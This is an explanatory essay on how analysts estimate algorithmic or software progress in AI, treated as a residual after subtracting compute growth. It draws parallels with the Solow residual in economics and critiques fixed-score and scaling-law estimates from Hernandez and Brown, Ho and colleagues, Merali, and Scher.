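# Algorithmic efficiency in AI forecasts and the unexplained residual

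## Compute, efficiency and the residual between them

Developers train an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute generally gives a more capable model. Methods and data also improve, so a developer today can match an old model with a small fraction of the operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This comparison comes from a newsletter by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. Most writers call this improvement algorithmic progress, but the newsletter prefers "software progress" because better data may account for much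 of it.

Many forecasts of AI extend two trends, one in compute and one in efficiency. Analysts can estimate compute from chips, running time and whatever details developers publish. They have no such record for efficiency, so they measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and call the remainder algorithmic progress, although it also includes the effects of anything they failed to count.

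### Scaling laws and effective compute

A language model's basic task is to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers make models larger and train them on more text, and researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the pattern. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works with a common form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

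L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. The loss cannot fall below L₀, however large N and D are. Researchers fit the other constants to data. Whitfill cites one experimental estimate of 0.37 for β, which means that ten times as much data shrinks the last term to about 43 per cent of its former size. Each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion, so each step needs ten times as much data as the one before and reduces the loss by less. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so the formula can also be used to relate loss to compute.

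A scaling law describes one training method. Suppose an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a given loss and a new method needs 2 × 10^23. The new method then has an efficiency gain of 5. The effective compute of a training run that uses the new method is its actual compute multiplied by 5, which is the compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss.

So effective compute is always relative to a baseline method, and a figure for it means little unless we know which one. The factor of 5 also strictly applies to only one level of loss. Epoch AI points out that the old and new curves are parallel in the usual picture. If the new curve is steeper, the same change in method gives a larger gain to a larger training run.

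### Efficiency by subtraction

Effective compute is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

growth in log effective compute = growth in log training compute + growth in log efficiency

This is an accounting identity, so it holds by definition, though the numbers people put into it can be badly off. Analysts estimate the left side from how much models improved, take the growth of training compute from whatever records exist, and then solve for efficiency.

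In a hypothetical year, models improve as much as they would have if developers had kept the old methods and used 30 times as much compute. Recorded training compute grew fivefold, so an analyst divides 30 by 5 and reports that efficiency rose sixfold. In base-10 logarithms, the calculation is 1.48 − 0.70 = 0.78.

Suppose the records were incomplete and compute really grew 10-fold. For the same models and scores, the efficiency gain then falls from 6-fold to 3-fold, because the missing factor of two in compute had been counted as algorithmic progress. That error may look tolerable over one year, but a forecaster who extends the higher rate for three years expects a 216-fold gain in efficiency, while one who extends the lower rate expects 27-fold.

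Missing compute distorts the estimated growth rate only when the missing share changes. An analyst who misses exactly half of all compute every year still gets the growth rate right. The share can change because developers often do not disclose training compute, and because some train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that the usual count then covers only the small model. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes the small one look remarkably efficient. If more developers adopt this practice each year, measured efficiency rises too.

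The figure of 30 is also an estimate. To derive it, an analyst converts a change in loss or test score into an amount of compute, using a scaling law to calculate how far the old method would have had to scale. If developers have tuned their newer models to do well on the tests used, the figure is too high, and the analyst attributes the excess to efficiency.

### The precedent in economics

Economists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when they tried to explain why national output had grown so much faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Robert Solow's formula of 1957 is the standard way to set the problem up:

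growth of A = growth of Y − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that capital and labour receive. A is what remains after the subtraction. Economists call it total factor productivity, or the Solow residual, and they call the method growth accounting.

Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large residual in 1956 and called it "a measure of our ignorance". In *Search for the Sources of Growth*, he recalled an early tendency to equate the residual with technical advance, which Solow's paper encouraged by formally modeling the residual as a shift in what the economy could produce from given inputs. Abramovitz thought the residual was "really a grab-bag". One big reason was that the measured inputs left out intangible capital such as education and on-the-job training.

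If the residual includes unmeasured inputs, measuring inputs better should shrink it. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) hypothesised that with accurate accounts of output and input, growth in total factor productivity would be negligible. They tested this on the US private economy from 1945 to 1965. With conventional measures, inputs explained 52.4 per cent of output growth. They then began to correct what they regarded as errors in those measures.

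They first changed how the accounts combined different inputs and outputs, weighting the growth of each by its share of total value. That left a residual of 1.49 per cent a year. They then corrected the prices. The official index for buildings and other structures mostly tracked what construction firms paid for their inputs, which had risen faster than the price of finished structures. The index therefore understated growth in the quantity of capital. With new price series for structures, equipment and inventories, the residual fell to 1.41 per cent.

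The next correction had a much larger effect. A machine that runs two shifts does more work than one that runs a single shift, yet both count equally in the stock of capital. Jorgenson and Griliches adjusted for this with data on how intensively factories used their electric motors, and they adjusted labour for hours and effort. The residual fell to 0.96 percentage points, and inputs explained 71.6 per cent of growth. Further corrections, including one to the weights for different kinds of capital, reduced the residual to 0.10 percentage points out of output growth of 3.59 per cent a year.

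In *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969), Edward Denison disputed Jorgenson and Griliches's residual of 0.10 percentage points. His own estimate, for 1950 to 1962, was 1.37. Part of the gap came from the choice of years. Jorgenson and Griliches started in 1945, when the economy was leaving wartime production, which made their residual as small as possible; starting in 1948 raised it to 0.74. For Denison's years their method gave 0.30, so the difference in period accounted for only 0.20 points of the disagreement. Denison also noticed that their residual grew 0.01 per cent a year from 1950 to 1961 and 2.01 per cent a year from 1961 to 1965, a jump that the business cycle could only partly explain.

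Most of the remaining gap came from how each side measured and weighted inputs. The largest single cause was the adjustment for the use of capital. This was also the step where Jorgenson and Griliches relied most on an assumption, because they took evidence on electric motors in manufacturing and applied it to all other capital. Denison also objected to their formula for how capital wears out, which removed half the stock after five years for equipment with an average life of about 15 years.

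There was also a conceptual worry. Denison had warned earlier that new knowledge disappears as a source of growth if one counts every rise in an input's productivity as more of that input. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that they did not do this. They kept prices and quantities separate, so their residual could have been large, and the hypothesis was testable. AI has a close parallel in training data. An analyst who counts better text as more text will find less algorithmic progress than one who counts words, even if the two agree about what happened.

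Ramey (2021) reports in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity* that Jorgenson and Griliches partly conceded the argument, revising their study over the next five years and assigning a much larger share of growth to productivity. The two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital. Better measurement shrank the residual, but the revised study did not eliminate it.

### A Solow residual for AI

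*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) applies the economists' subtraction directly to AI in an experiment. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them tasks from their own professions, such as interpreting the results of a statistical test or revising a report on a factory investment. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. The models ranged from Meta's Llama-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Merali's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

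The decomposition uses two regressions on the logarithm of task time. In the first, log time falls by 0.0069 for each month later that a model was released, or 0.083 a year. In the second, it falls by 0.0608 for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. Merali puts the growth of compute over the period at about 6.1 times a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so compute contributes 0.048 a year. Merali calls the remaining 0.035 algorithmic progress, "effectively the Solow residual of AI production", and includes in it better model architecture, software optimisation and users learning to work with the tools. The abstract gives the split as 56 per cent compute and 44 per cent algorithms, but the discussion gives 58 and 42, which is what the rounded numbers imply.

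The minutes can be converted into the terms of the accounting identity. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.0608, then a year's total of 0.083 is equivalent to increasing compute about 23-fold. Developers actually increased compute 6.1-fold, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 3.8 times a year. This estimate is very sensitive to the compute coefficient, and halving the coefficient raises the efficiency gain to nearly 90 times a year.

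The standard error on the coefficient is 0.0593, almost as large as the coefficient itself (p ≈ 0.31), and Merali acknowledges that this makes the split between compute and algorithms uncertain. A rough 95 per cent interval for the yearly compute effect runs from −0.04 to 0.14. Even if we treat the total as exact, the residual could lie anywhere from −0.06 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with algorithms accounting for all of the improvement or none of it.

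In an earlier study of translators, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) tested 300 professionals with 13 models and found that ten times more compute improved their speed by 12.3 per cent. If the later calculation used that figure, compute alone would account for 0.09 or 0.10 a year, more than the total of 0.083, and the residual would be slightly negative. The negative value can't be taken literally, because translators are not consultants, but it gives some sense of how easily the residual changes.

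The method also has a problem that more participants would not fix. A reader of *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* pointed out that training compute and software efficiency both rise over time, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the gains from better software to compute. Subtracting this inflated compute effect from the total makes the residual too small. If every newer model had used more compute in exact step with its release date, the regression would attribute the entire improvement to compute and the residual would be zero, however good the new algorithms were. Random assignment ensures that the workers who got GPT-5 resemble those who got Llama-2, but it cannot separate the effects of compute and release date within a set of 13 models.

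The obvious remedy is a single regression with both variables, which Merali describes in the plan of the analysis but does not report in the appendix's thirty tables. The two published regressions also cover different people, since the one on release date includes the workers without AI, whom Merali places at November 2022, and the one on compute leaves them out. If having any AI saves time, including these workers raises the total and therefore the residual, which is the opposite of the reader's bias. The tables do not show which effect is larger. The finding that people finish faster with newer models is reasonably secure (p ≈ 0.04), but the 44 per cent figure deserves very little weight.

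### Three uses of the word

Writers on AI progress use "residual" for at least three different things, and it is easy to slide between them.

The accounting identity yields the residual trend, which is the rate per year left over after removing the growth of compute. Merali's 0.035 and the sixfold gain in the invented example are both residual trends.

The error term is the scatter of single models around a fitted line. Whitfill separates it from the trend in a note on Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which put a time trend into a scaling law. Taken literally, a pure time trend means that every developer has equally good methods in any given year, and Whitfill finds that hard to believe. He therefore writes the efficiency with which a model uses its data as:

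q = exp(β′ × years elapsed + ε)

The trend is β′. The error term ε is positive for a developer ahead of the field that year and negative for one behind it. Because ε averages zero, a large scatter isn't evidence of fast progress.

Scatter can still distort the estimate of the trend. Suppose developers with better methods also tend to use more data. The fitted formula then attributes some of the gains from their methods to data and underestimates the rate of progress. If they tend to use less data, because they can lead without it, the formula overestimates the rate. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 per cent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and −0.5 gave 93 per cent. He warns against reading much into the exact figures, which depend on how much scatter he assumed.

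Forecasters must use judgement to allow for whatever the measurements leave out. The Epoch AI newsletter reviews the published estimates and finds that none fully captures improvements in post-training (the stages after the main text-prediction run). Its best guess for all software progress is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, though it adds that this guess might change from day to day. Anthropic has published what it calls an informal estimate of a factor of 3 a year for post-training alone, but does not explain the figure.

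Such guesses may well be better than leaving the item out. But they were not calculated by subtraction, and they do not combine cleanly with numbers that were. Several of the measured trends already include some post-training gains, because the models in the data had been post-trained. A forecaster who multiplies one of those trends by a separate allowance for post-training counts some of the progress twice.

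## How much less compute a fixed score needs each year

Subtraction requires a scaling law to convert scores into compute. Comparing models with the same score avoids this conversion. Two models that perform equally well have the same effective compute, so if the newer one used less training compute, the reduction is a gain in efficiency.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
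2. List every model that reaches the score, in order of release, and keep only the models that used less training compute than all the earlier ones.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against release date and fit a straight line.
4. Read the slope as an annual rate. With base-10 logarithms, a line that falls by s a year means that the compute needed shrinks by a factor of 10^s a year.

In a hypothetical example, a model released in January 2024 reaches the chosen score with 10^25 FLOP, one from July 2024 needs 4 × 10^24, and one from January 2025 needs 10^24. Step 2 excludes a fourth model, from October 2024, which used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the July model had already reached the score with less. The three remaining logarithms are 25, 24.6 and 24, and the fitted line falls by 1 a year, so the analyst reports a tenfold annual gain. This is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed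 to match what an earlier model could already do.

### The first measurements

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the operations that newer image-recognition networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the wave of interest in the technology. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of images in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained the newer networks to that score, mostly from open-source code. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

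Hernandez and Brown ran most of the training themselves, so they knew how much compute it took, which later analysts usually have to estimate. But small decisions still changed the result. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only the compute used up to that point would have cut the efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Many of the newer models first hit the target at the same point in training, when a preset schedule cut the size of each adjustment to the model tenfold. Smoothing that schedule often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in its final accuracy.

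The rate also depended on the task. In machine translation, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier while using 61 times less compute, a reduction of about 4 times a year.

### How hard a score to choose

Hernandez and Brown worried that their result might depend on the performance level they had picked. They checked a harder target, the accuracy of a later network called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as before.

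The agreement does not hold for harder targets. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for several accuracy thresholds on ImageNet, counting only a model's first guess. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, every 5.4 months at 84 per cent, and every 0.67 months at 88 per cent. Epoch AI describes this as about a tenfold difference, which is right for the halving times, but the annual rates differ far more. The compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.9 a year at 60 per cent and roughly 250,000 a year at 88 per cent, with almost all of the change occurring between 84 and 88 per cent.

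Newer designs save more compute at harder thresholds because older methods improve more and more slowly as developers scale them up. An early design can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so the saving is moderate. At a hard threshold, it may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute or may never get there, so the saving has no upper limit. Fixed-score estimates are therefore most trustworthy well below the frontier, at scores that older methods could plausibly have reached, although forecasters mostly care about the frontier.

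### Sixteen times or sixty

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the annual fall in required compute at between 3 and 60 times. The upper figure matches an analysis of language models that Scher published in 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, after correcting some entries, and used only the estimates that Epoch rates as confident or likely. For capability he used the Intelligence Index, at that time an average of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. He then applied the fixed-score method at every fifth point of the index:

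| Minimum score | Fall in compute per year | Models on the line | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 |
| 20 | 8.6× | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
| 40 | 16.5× | 6 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | Feb–Sep 2025 |
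| 50 | 2.1× | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 |
| 60 | 5.7× | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 |

The median is a 16-fold reduction per year. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, choosing the weights by judgement and giving zero weight to scores of 50 and above, where each line has only two models. That average is a 57-fold reduction per year, which he rounds to 60.

Much of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from a single row, the one for a score of 45. On that row's fitted line, the compute needed falls about 330-fold in under seven months, or 30,000-fold at an annual rate. Without that row, the weighted average drops to about 25. The first model on the line is xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and reached the same score with far less compute, and Scher acknowledges that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week.

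A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for the results, since many people believe their developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 points is still very steep, at about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year.

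The commenter's broader objection was that the method was unreliable because its results varied too widely and depended too much on choices that should not matter. When Scher included models with weaker compute estimates, one band gave a rate above 10^16× a year. He replied that he was not confident in any particular number, but claimed that catch-up progress is well above the 3× a year he had previously believed, a figure based only on the main text-prediction stage of training. His overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

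That more modest claim holds up fairly well. Every line in the table with more than two models on it falls by a factor of at least 8 a year, and using only the confident compute estimates still gives a median of 13. The commenter agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress. But the rows are not independent. The first four all start with GPT-4, because Scher's data contained almost no weaker models from before 2023. If an earlier model trained with less compute had already scored 10, the line at 10 would start lower and fall less steeply.

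Errors in the compute estimates can also steepen the slope. Step 2 keeps the model that has used the least compute so far, so an underestimate can put a model on the line, while an overestimate usually just removes it. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a reduction of about 200 times a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models. Leaving out proprietary models can steepen the slope too. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, and if it used less compute than Grok 3, as Scher thought plausible, including it would have made that line less steep.

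Scher also checked the trend against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, performed better, and took 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold saving, or about 46-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the extra compute this uses offsets some of the saving in training. Scher estimates that it cost about $38 to run through the index, against $3.40 for the older model.

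### A prediction for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that one year later the lowest-compute model to reach 65 would use about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter, assuming that the index would behave regularly over the year, predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 12.7-fold reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

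In January 2026, version 4.0 of the index replaced the one Scher had used, dropping three tests and adding three harder ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. VentureBeat reported that, by the company's comparison, the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale, against 73 on the old. In September, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, which kept only three of Scher's ten tests. The two leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 53 on it.

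No model on the list therefore reached 65, not even models far more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so the prediction cannot be resolved as written. This is not evidence of slow progress, because the scale changed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted on 17 August that a small Qwen model had scored 52, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. A few weeks later, on version 4.3, the same DeepSeek model scored 36 instead of 53.

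To settle the matter, someone would have to run the ten original tests on the models of September 2026, or score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the newer version and find the model that matches it with the least compute. Even then, the two predictions overlap so much that most outcomes would be consistent with both.

Qwen 3.8 27B, the small model Willison wrote about, has 27 billion parameters and nearly matched a model with 1.7 trillion. That is suggestive, but a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. The usual approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the commenter's central prediction. Judging from Qwen 3.8 27B who was closer would require knowing how many tokens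 it was trained on.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Artificial Analysis keeps changing its tests because models keep outgrowing them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent.

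Scores from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put all the benchmarks on a common scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit assigns the second a higher D. It can then compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new one tested only on the hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so both can be used afterward to measure efficiency.

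Their main estimate relates capability to training compute F through

C = k log F + b

with a natural logarithm. The parameter k is the capability gained from scaling up compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

To separate k from b, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that share methods and data but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Their average k is 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the central estimate is that a fixed score needs about 6 times less compute each year.

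The three families give different estimates, however. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. A lower k raises the estimated rate in two ways. If compute adds less capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement, so Δb is larger. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute. Across the families' confidence intervals, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

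Ho and colleagues also applied the fixed-score method, which requires no estimate of k. They grouped models into overlapping bands 0.3 capability units wide and fitted a line through the record-low compute in each. The ten bands gave annual rates from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. This is essentially Scher's method with a different capability scale, and it has the same weakness, because each line depends on a handful of models. Ho and colleagues put it in an appendix as a check. Scher objected that their preferred method estimates k from only 12 models. The objection is fair, but having more models helps little when two or three of them can set the slope of a line.

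The highest figure, about 20 times a year with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 40, comes from a regression of capability on compute and release date, using all the models. Compute and methods improved together over the period, so the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all the models but left out the date, k rose to 0.22 and the rate fell to about 3 times a year. That version attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, the same bias that lowers the residual in Merali's experiment.

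The estimates of 6, 10 and 20 draw on much the same data and differ mostly in how much of the improvement they attribute to compute. The broad overlap between their ranges is some evidence that the rate exceeds the 1.7 times a year that Hernandez and Brown found for images, but it gives little reason to prefer one of the three figures.

### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on material that resembles the benchmark. This would hardly change the slope if every model benefited equally, but if later models benefit more, they reach the chosen score with less compute and the line becomes steeper, even if their abilities elsewhere have not improved. The commenter thought this was happening in Scher's data, and Scher accepted it as an important limitation. His index also included tests of tool use, and two years earlier almost nobody had trained models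 for that.

To look for signs of the problem, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those on which at least one major developer had published its own results and those on which none had. On average, models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Random splits often produced gaps nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so this is weak evidence of any effect.

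It isn't strong evidence against one either. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.12 equals the effect of doubling training compute. If only the newer of two models had that advantage, the apparent saving between them would be twice the real one. The test also compares averages over all models, while the slope depends on whether the gap grows over time.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

All of this concerns capabilities that some model already had. Frontier progress, the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no earlier model had, is much harder to observe. Hernandez and Brown imagined developers scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The gain at the frontier is the compute this would have taken divided by the compute the 2018 models used. Nobody trained those giant 2012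 models, so Hernandez and Brown instead multiplied the 25-fold gain they had measured at AlexNet's level up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in the largest training runs. They called the result, a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, speculative.

Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress because a developer trying to set a record has little reason to find out how little compute it could have used. Its followers know that the capability is possible, may know something about how the leader achieved it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. The fixed-score method then selects the follower that used the least compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could annualize this difference into an efficiency gain of 5^12, or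 about 244 million, times a year.

Their own results show a smaller gap. Among the models that led in capability, methods improved by the equivalent of a factor of 6 each year. Among the models with the best methods for their date, regardless of capability, the factor was 9, with estimates from 3 to 40.

Hernandez and Brown give a reason to think that fixed-score measurements may understate progress. Such a measurement starts when the first model reaches the score, so it leaves out every improvement that made the score reachable. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, to play Go at the level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. On this view, the 44-fold gain after AlexNet may be much smaller than the gain AlexNet itself represented.

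The comparison gets harder still if new methods help large training runs more than small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rules this out by assuming that k stays constant over time, an assumption Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the assumption because algorithmic progress so far has largely favoured large scales. It gives an extreme case in which capability grows in proportion to the quality of algorithms, A, only while training compute, T, is greater than A. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T², however good the algorithms become. The compute needed to catch up to a capability C could then never fall below √C, while a developer with growing compute could keep advancing.

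A forecaster who wants to know what a laboratory could achieve with a fixed stock of chips needs the frontier rate, and Scher's 16 and 60 are not estimates of it. A regulator who restricts training runs above a certain size needs the catch-up rate, and the uncertainty in that rate matters a great deal. *The Closing Window* warns that such a limit has to come down as training takes less compute. At 3 times a year, a model that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25 two years later. At 60 times a year, it would take about 3 × 10^22.

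## Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

The fixed-score method discards most of its data because it fits the trend line only to models that set a new record for low compute. An analyst can instead add release date as a variable to a scaling law, fit it to all the models, and estimate how much models of a given size improved each year.

Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image recognition, in the same paper that showed how strongly fixed-score rates depend on the threshold. They modelled ImageNet accuracy as a function of compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) then applied the approach to text.

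They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of test text, two taken from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they also had the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then removed about 50 more models by keeping at most three from any one paper, so that a group with many similar models could not dominate the fit.

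### An efficiency for parameters and one for data

The formula starts from the scaling law L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues replace the number of parameters N and the amount of data D with effective versions:

N_eff = N × exp(a × t)

D_eff = D × exp(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and a and b are yearly growth rates. If b is 0.7, the effective size of a fixed body of text doubles each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 0.69/(a + b) years.

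The rates of progress, a and b, cannot be observed directly. The fit estimates how fast each term falls with the date and how fast it falls with N or D, and the rate of progress is the first estimate divided by the second. For the data term, b = β_year/β, where β_year is the yearly fall in the logarithm of that term when D is fixed.

In the final version of the paper, β_year is 0.038 and β is 0.030. So with a constant amount of data, the data term falls by about 3.7 per cent a year. To get the same fall by adding data, a developer would need about 3.5 times as much, since exp(0.038/0.030) ≈ 3.5. A modest annual improvement in loss therefore implies a large efficiency gain, because extra data lowers the loss so little. If β were ten times larger, about 13 per cent more data would match the same improvement.

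The conversion from lower loss to greater efficiency is just as steep for single inventions. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models, lowers the reducible part of the loss by 5.4 per cent compared with older designs. At a training compute of 10^25 FLOP, they convert this into a 9.6-fold efficiency gain, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

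The formula comes in many variants. The constants or the exponents can differ between the three test sets, for instance, or the exponents themselves can change over time. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing result. In the version they preferred, A and B differ by test set while the exponents and the rates of progress are common to all three. It explains about 91 per cent of the variation in the held-out results. Most versions omit the floor L₀, because the data say little about where it lies. ​

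### Eight months, with two different intervals

The headline result is that the compute needed for a fixed loss halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. That number stayed the same between the first version of the paper, in March 2024, and the final one for the NeurIPS conference. Nearly everything around it changed:

| Halving time in months | First version | Final version |
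|---|---|---|
| Headline | 8 (5–14) | 8 (2–22) |
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) |

The first version gives 95 per cent intervals. The final version mostly gives 90 per cent intervals, but it labels the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months as 90 per cent in one place and 95 per cent in another.

The first headline interval matches the uncertainty within the preferred formula, while the second, wider one matches the spread across all the formulas. The move to a 90 per cent interval does not explain the widening, since that alone would have made the interval narrower. Epoch AI, whose researchers led the work, still gives the narrower interval in its online summary. A range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to an annual factor between 5.3 and 1.8, and 2 to 22 months to one between 64 and 1.5. Ho and colleagues are sceptical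 of the very fast end, but several formulas predict the held-out models about equally well, so the wider interval better reflects what the data can establish.

Ho and colleagues describe the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as consistent with prior work, but this is weak support, because an interval from 1.5 to 64 times a year also contains Scher's figures of 16 and 57.

The paper also calculates that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. That is 14.4 halvings of the compute needed, which would take 9.6 years at eight months each. The calculation covers only nine of the dataset's eleven years because it starts in 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute is known. The difference between 9.6 and nine years comes from rounding. The combined estimate in the final version is 7.5 months, and nine years contain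 14.4 periods of that length.

With a halving time of exactly eight months, the total over nine years would be about 11,600. Rounding the halving time by half a month therefore changes the total by nearly a factor of two. The same calculation applied to the final interval gives a total anywhere from 30 to 10^16.

Ho and colleagues note that they never observe a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. Early researchers rarely trained language models with very large amounts of compute, so there was little compute to save. Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from the fitted rate, and they warn against inferring that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one.

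They also tried a version of the fixed-score method. The compute needed to match the loss of Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match a later model called ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. These are annual factors of 2.0 and 1.7, slower than the headline rate but inside its interval. The first version of the paper used three reference models instead and found halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. This direct check provides only limited evidence because so few models are near each loss level.

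### The unstable split

The fitted coefficients suggest that researchers learned to use data far more efficiently, but not parameters. In the final version, data efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, while the trend for parameters is −0.001, practically zero.

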